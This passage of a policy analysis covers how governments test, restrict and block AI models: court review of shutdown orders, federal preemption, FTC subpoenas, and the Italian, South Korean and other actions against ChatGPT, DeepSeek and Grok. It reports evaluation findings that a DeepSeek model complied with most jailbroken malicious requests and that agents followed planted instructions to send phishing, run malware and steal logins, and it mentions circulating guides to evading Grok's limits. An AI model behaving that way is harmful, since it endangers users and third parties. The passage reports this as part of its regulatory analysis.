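| The risk is imminent | Signs that someone would soon use the model this way | Depends on how the judge reads "imminent" |

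Even the first claim takes time to establish. If the model succeeds in three of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%, and the developer's lawyers would stress the lower figure. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 21% to 40%, but 100 runs take ten days at ten runs a day.

The second claim is harder to establish. Extensive testing of Fable 5 before its launch missed the bypass that Amazon reported two days afterward. Testers who found nothing by 31 March would have no evidence that the safeguards could fail, even if someone went on to break them in April.

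The judge also needs time to rule. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon, Judge Lin took 17 days to issue a temporary order. At that pace, Commerce would have to file by 14 March to get a ruling before the launch. The testers would have 13 days, ten of which they would spend measuring the success rate. A judge could rule much faster in an emergency, but with less evidence.

The case could depend on how the judge interprets "imminent". Before the launch no customer has the model, so Commerce is unlikely to have evidence of a planned attack. If the judge required such evidence, the government could almost never block an unreleased model. If the judge required only that anyone could use the model for an attack on launch day, Commerce could easily prove the fourth claim once it had proved the other three. The FRONTIER Act leans towards the second reading, because it defines an imminent catastrophic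 risk as a "present or impending" one, which means the risk has to exist now but an attack does not have to be close.

That bill would also give the testers more time. If the secretary issued a provisional order on 30 March, the testers could have up to 45 more days, or about 75 in total, close to the eleven weeks that METR spent at Anthropic. But the bill does not require the developer to keep giving government testers access to the model during the extra days, so the additional evidence might have to come from the licensed evaluator.

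### Should a judge decide before or after the shutdown?

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended court approval, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Anthropic had recently faced what Judge Lin ruled was retaliation by the Pentagon, and then the June order against Fable 5. A judge would have asked to see Amazon's findings before approving that order. Court approval also protects businesses that depend on a model, since they lose a service when officials wrongly halt it.

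Cimino wanted courts to be able to act on frontier AI as quickly as they already can on urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that under workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. He argues that frontier AI needs a procedure at least that fast, because some mistakes may be impossible to undo. He wants officials to be able to "take it down first" and argue afterwards.

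Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model than it is today. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model available. A judge might still consider that harm, since it is the reason for the petition, but the wording would favour the developer in a close case.

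The argument for acting before a court hearing is strongest for open-weight models, because a ruling even a day after the weights are published is nearly useless. A late ruling on a proprietary model still helps, unless an attack has already done irreversible damage.

But the FRONTIER Act goes too far the other way. Until Commerce made a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one, and the hearing officer would work for Commerce. The June controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end before a judge saw it. Under the Act, Anthropic would at least have received the reasons for the order, the conditions for lifting it and a right to see the evidence at a hearing. A better compromise would let officials suspend a model for a few days while a judge reviewed the evidence.

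Neither proposal would clearly prevent another order like the one in June. Cimino said that Anthropic's draft would leave export controls in place. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own procedure. But they could avoid that procedure by citing a different danger, such as the foreign military intelligence risk in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter.

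### Federal override of state laws

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one set of national rules. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its override of state law is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. State attorneys general could ask to receive developers' incident reports and sue over violations of the federal rules.

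The FRONTIER Act bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" substantive obligations on developers, but California could argue that duties already in force are not new. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive because it falls outside the three subjects that the bill overrides. The bill has no whistleblower protection of its own, although DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* reports that the June draft from which it grew did.

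The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while the FRONTIER Act's override has no end date. A permanent override is easier to justify if federal officials can tighten the rules as models improve. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce update its requirements for safety frameworks every year, whereas under Anthropic's draft only Congress could strengthen the rules.

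Anthropic has since retreated on this point. Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and said that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. ifeng's *Anthropic CEO Amodei to Push Personally for US AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei went further in early December, writing that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states may exceed. He also promised to support mandatory testing, employee-like access for evaluators, and the power to delay or block a dangerous model. Anthropic's next draft will be better evidence of its position than either statement.

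### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

Federal officials can already subpoena a developer's internal safety records without its consent. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

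The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, FTC investigators can check its records to see whether it did. State laws such as SB 53 may make this power more useful by requiring developers to publish more statements that the FTC can check.

Consumer law is a poor substitute for a safety test. Subpoenas for documents and testimony do not give the FTC a model to examine, and a developer that admits its model is dangerous has not deceived anyone about the danger. The FTC could call the release unfair, but it would have to show that consumers face a substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Such cases usually take far longer than the few weeks before a launch. The FTC also normally keeps the records it collects confidential,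 so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case.

### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* says strong AI legislation is now much more likely, partly because campaign groups that favour AI safety did well.

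This may not help the FRONTIER Act. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and Obernolte will then be in the minority. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper. Democrats may therefore prefer to write a stricter bill with a narrower override of state laws.

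President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In early November he said he didn't mind "guardrails", but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Investigations by the new majority are more likely than a new law, because congressional committees can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. They could demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study, or ask Commerce for the analysis behind its June order.

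## Blocking services: ChatGPT in Italy, DeepSeek and Grok

Several governments have blocked or restricted chatbots without special access to the models. Their regulators relied on privacy, online safety and internet content laws. They looked at what any customer could see, such as a service's answers, sign-up page and privacy policy, and asked the company for the rest. This approach would reveal little about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, but it is often enough when the output itself is harmful, such as a fake nude picture of a real person.

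### ChatGPT in Italy

In spring 2023 Italy became the first Western country to block ChatGPT. On 20 March the service had leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. That article lets a regulator limit or ban a company's use of personal data.

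The Garante's complaints, restated in a later decision (Garante Privacy, 2024), included OpenAI's collection of personal data to train its algorithms, ChatGPT's false statements about people, and the lack of any age check on a service meant for users over 13. An official with an ordinary account could verify the last two.

The order restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data and did not mention switching off the chatbot. But ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met certain conditions, most of them by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

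By then OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it uses personal data and had given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. It also asked Italian users to confirm their age, but a child could pass this check by pressing a button. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements about people, so it offered to delete the information instead. The order therefore improved users' rights and the sign-up process but left the model's tendency to invent facts about people largely unchanged.

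Many Italians probably got round the ChatGPT block. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians' use of tools for bypassing censorship rose significantly. The recovery suggests that programmers regained access to ChatGPT, though some may have managed without it.

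The legal dispute lasted much longer than the four-week block. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company appealed.

### DeepSeek's app in Italy and South Korea

The Garante used the same article against DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, days after the Chinese chatbot became popular worldwide. This time the company did not cooperate. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR.

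Officials checked these claims. The app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores and DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, but the website still worked in Italy. According to the law firm Bird & Bird in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, the Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to Italians and that the GDPR applied. This meant DeepSeek had to appoint a representative in the EU, whom regulators could have contacted. DeepSeek also disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China.

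The app had already left the stores when the order was issued, so the order did not cause its removal, but the Garante's questions two days before the order may have prompted it. Dataconomy's *La prima pietra l'Italia blocca DeepSeek rispetto alle preoccupazioni sulla privacy* (2025) reported that some Italians who had installed the app still received answers. An app store can stop new downloads, but only the company or an internet provider can cut off people who already have the app.

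DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. The company admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law and agreed to suspend new downloads from 15 February 2025. The suspension did not affect people who already had the app or used DeepSeek on a computer, according to PBS News' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, could only advise these users not to enter personal information.

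In April the Commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data without their consent to companies in China and the United States. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek told the Commission that it did this to improve the service and had stopped on 10 April (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *S Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*).

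The Commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had transferred, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. If DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the force of a formal order and it would have 60 days to report on its progress, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations before the app returned to the stores on 28 April with a Korean privacy policy.

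Stopping the transfer of prompts probably protected more people than the ten-week suspension, which affected only new users of the app. The change on DeepSeek's servers also covered existing users. But officials had to rely partly on DeepSeek's word, because a customer cannot see where a company sends a prompt after receiving it.

### What a ban on the app leaves running

Neither country's action affected DeepSeek's weights, which anyone could download for free. A hospital in Milan could run the model on its own computers and send nothing to China, so the Garante's privacy complaint would not apply. Other companies could also offer the model, and Microsoft had added DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud service the day before the Italian order.

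Running DeepSeek's model privately lets users control where their data goes, but it does not fix problems with how the model behaves. DeepSeek cannot repair a private copy, and the European Commission could not retrieve one if it ordered a recall under the AI Act.

Testers benefit from the same openness, because they don't need DeepSeek's permission. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It ran downloaded weights on its own servers and compared the models with four American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The main safety and security results were:

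| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak | R1-0528 complied with 94% | Complied with 8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in an AI agent's task | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to follow them, on average | Baseline |
| Inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Repeated four times as many | Baseline |

In the second test, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all in a simulation. Even well-meaning users are at risk, because an email they ask an agent to summarise may contain hidden instructions. CAISI also found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

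There are good reasons to question the evaluation's neutrality. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. When CAISI published the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that American AI "dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. His department promotes American exports, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A comparison of political bias that tests only for Chinese propaganda also cannot detect an American model's own slant.

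The comparison may also favour models that a company hosts, because the company can add filters that downloaded weights lack. Including gpt-oss, whose weights are public, reduces this problem. The jailbreak result is hard to dismiss as political, because the gap between 94% and 8% is very large and other researchers can download R1-0528 and try the same technique.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites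 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, based on a sample, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

X first blamed its users. A statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Governments instead held the company responsible, under four different laws:

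| Government | Legal basis | Action | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 2020 rules that bar online services from spreading prohibited content | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Lifted the block on 1 February, with conditions |
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Lifted the block on 23 January |
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | No finding |
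| European Union | Digital Services Act | Opened an investigation of X on 26 January | No decision |

Malaysia's regulator sent X and its AI developer, xAI, two notices before blocking Grok. It complained that they relied mainly on users to report bad images, which does not stop Grok from making them. The blocks in both countries were incomplete. The Guardian found that people could still reach Grok through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, and that Grok's account on X still replied to users in Malaysia.

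In mid-January X promised to stop Grok from "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal (IT Brief UK, *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk*, 2026). By then two countries had blocked Grok and Britain had opened its case, so it is impossible to say which of these prompted the promise. The fix was incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said that the people in them had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, while guides to evading the restrictions circulated openly (Clubic, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*, 2026).

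The British case exposed a gap in the law. The Online Safety Act covers images that people share with one another, so Ofcom, the communications regulator, could investigate X. But if someone used the separate Grok app to make an illegal picture and kept it, Ofcom could not investigate how the app had created it (Ofcom, 2026). Britain's privacy regulator opened its own investigation on 3 February into how xAI developed Grok and whether it had adequate safeguards.

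Ofcom collected its own evidence as well as demanding documents. Digital Policy Alert records that in February and March its researchers tested X and Grok through accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. This was black-box testing, but Ofcom chose the questions and did not need X's consent. Ofcom also found that some users who had not proved their age could see pornography on X, and the company fixed this at once. In October, Ofcom set that part of the case aside to concentrate on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

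Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to make internet providers block the site, but it has said it will not do so routinely because of the effect on free expression. Blocking X would cut off X for millions of people who never used Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia avoided this by blocking Grok and leaving X online, but this also allowed Grok's account on X to keep replying.

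The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment beforehand if Grok was likely to have a critical effect on those risks (IT-Online). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". These reports are stronger evidence against X than the images alone, because they suggest that X never looked for the danger. They show that letting a company decide what its own assessment covers is a weakness.

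### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The EU added the ban through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026. Officials no longer have to find a breach of privacy law or show that a social network managed its risks badly. They can act against the AI system itself, even if nobody shares the images, which closes the kind of gap Ofcom encountered.

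A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations, according to the text quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*:

1. **Purpose.** The system is meant to produce such material.
2. **Poor safeguards.** The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate measures to prevent it and to correct misuse.

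The second test would apply to a general chatbot like Grok. A regulator can use an ordinary account to repeat the prompt and check whether an outcome is reproducible. Proving that the safeguards work is much harder, because by the 3/*n* rule, 300 attempts without a forbidden image would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1%.

The ban is harder to apply to open-weight image models. If a user must retrain a model before it will produce nudes, the developer could argue that the retraining is a significant technical modification. The person who retrains the model and offers the result as an app would then be breaking the law, not the developer. The ban does not cover someone who retrains a model for private use, because the AI Act exempts people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

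The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, which may not deter an owner who expects not to be caught.

Early enforcement was weak. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only one that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. This fits the pattern seen in the DeepSeek case, that orders work best on companies within the regulator's reach.

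One day is too short a time to judge the ban. The Commission has begun with companies it can reach, sending formal requests to Apple, Google and Meta asking how they prevent the spread of these tools. If app stores and advertising networks drop a nudification service, it loses customers even if its owner ignores European officials. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are better than vigorous enforcement of existing rules. The ban covers apps that the case against X does not cover, but the Commission had still not decided that case ten months after opening it, so her doubt about enforcement also applies to the new rule.
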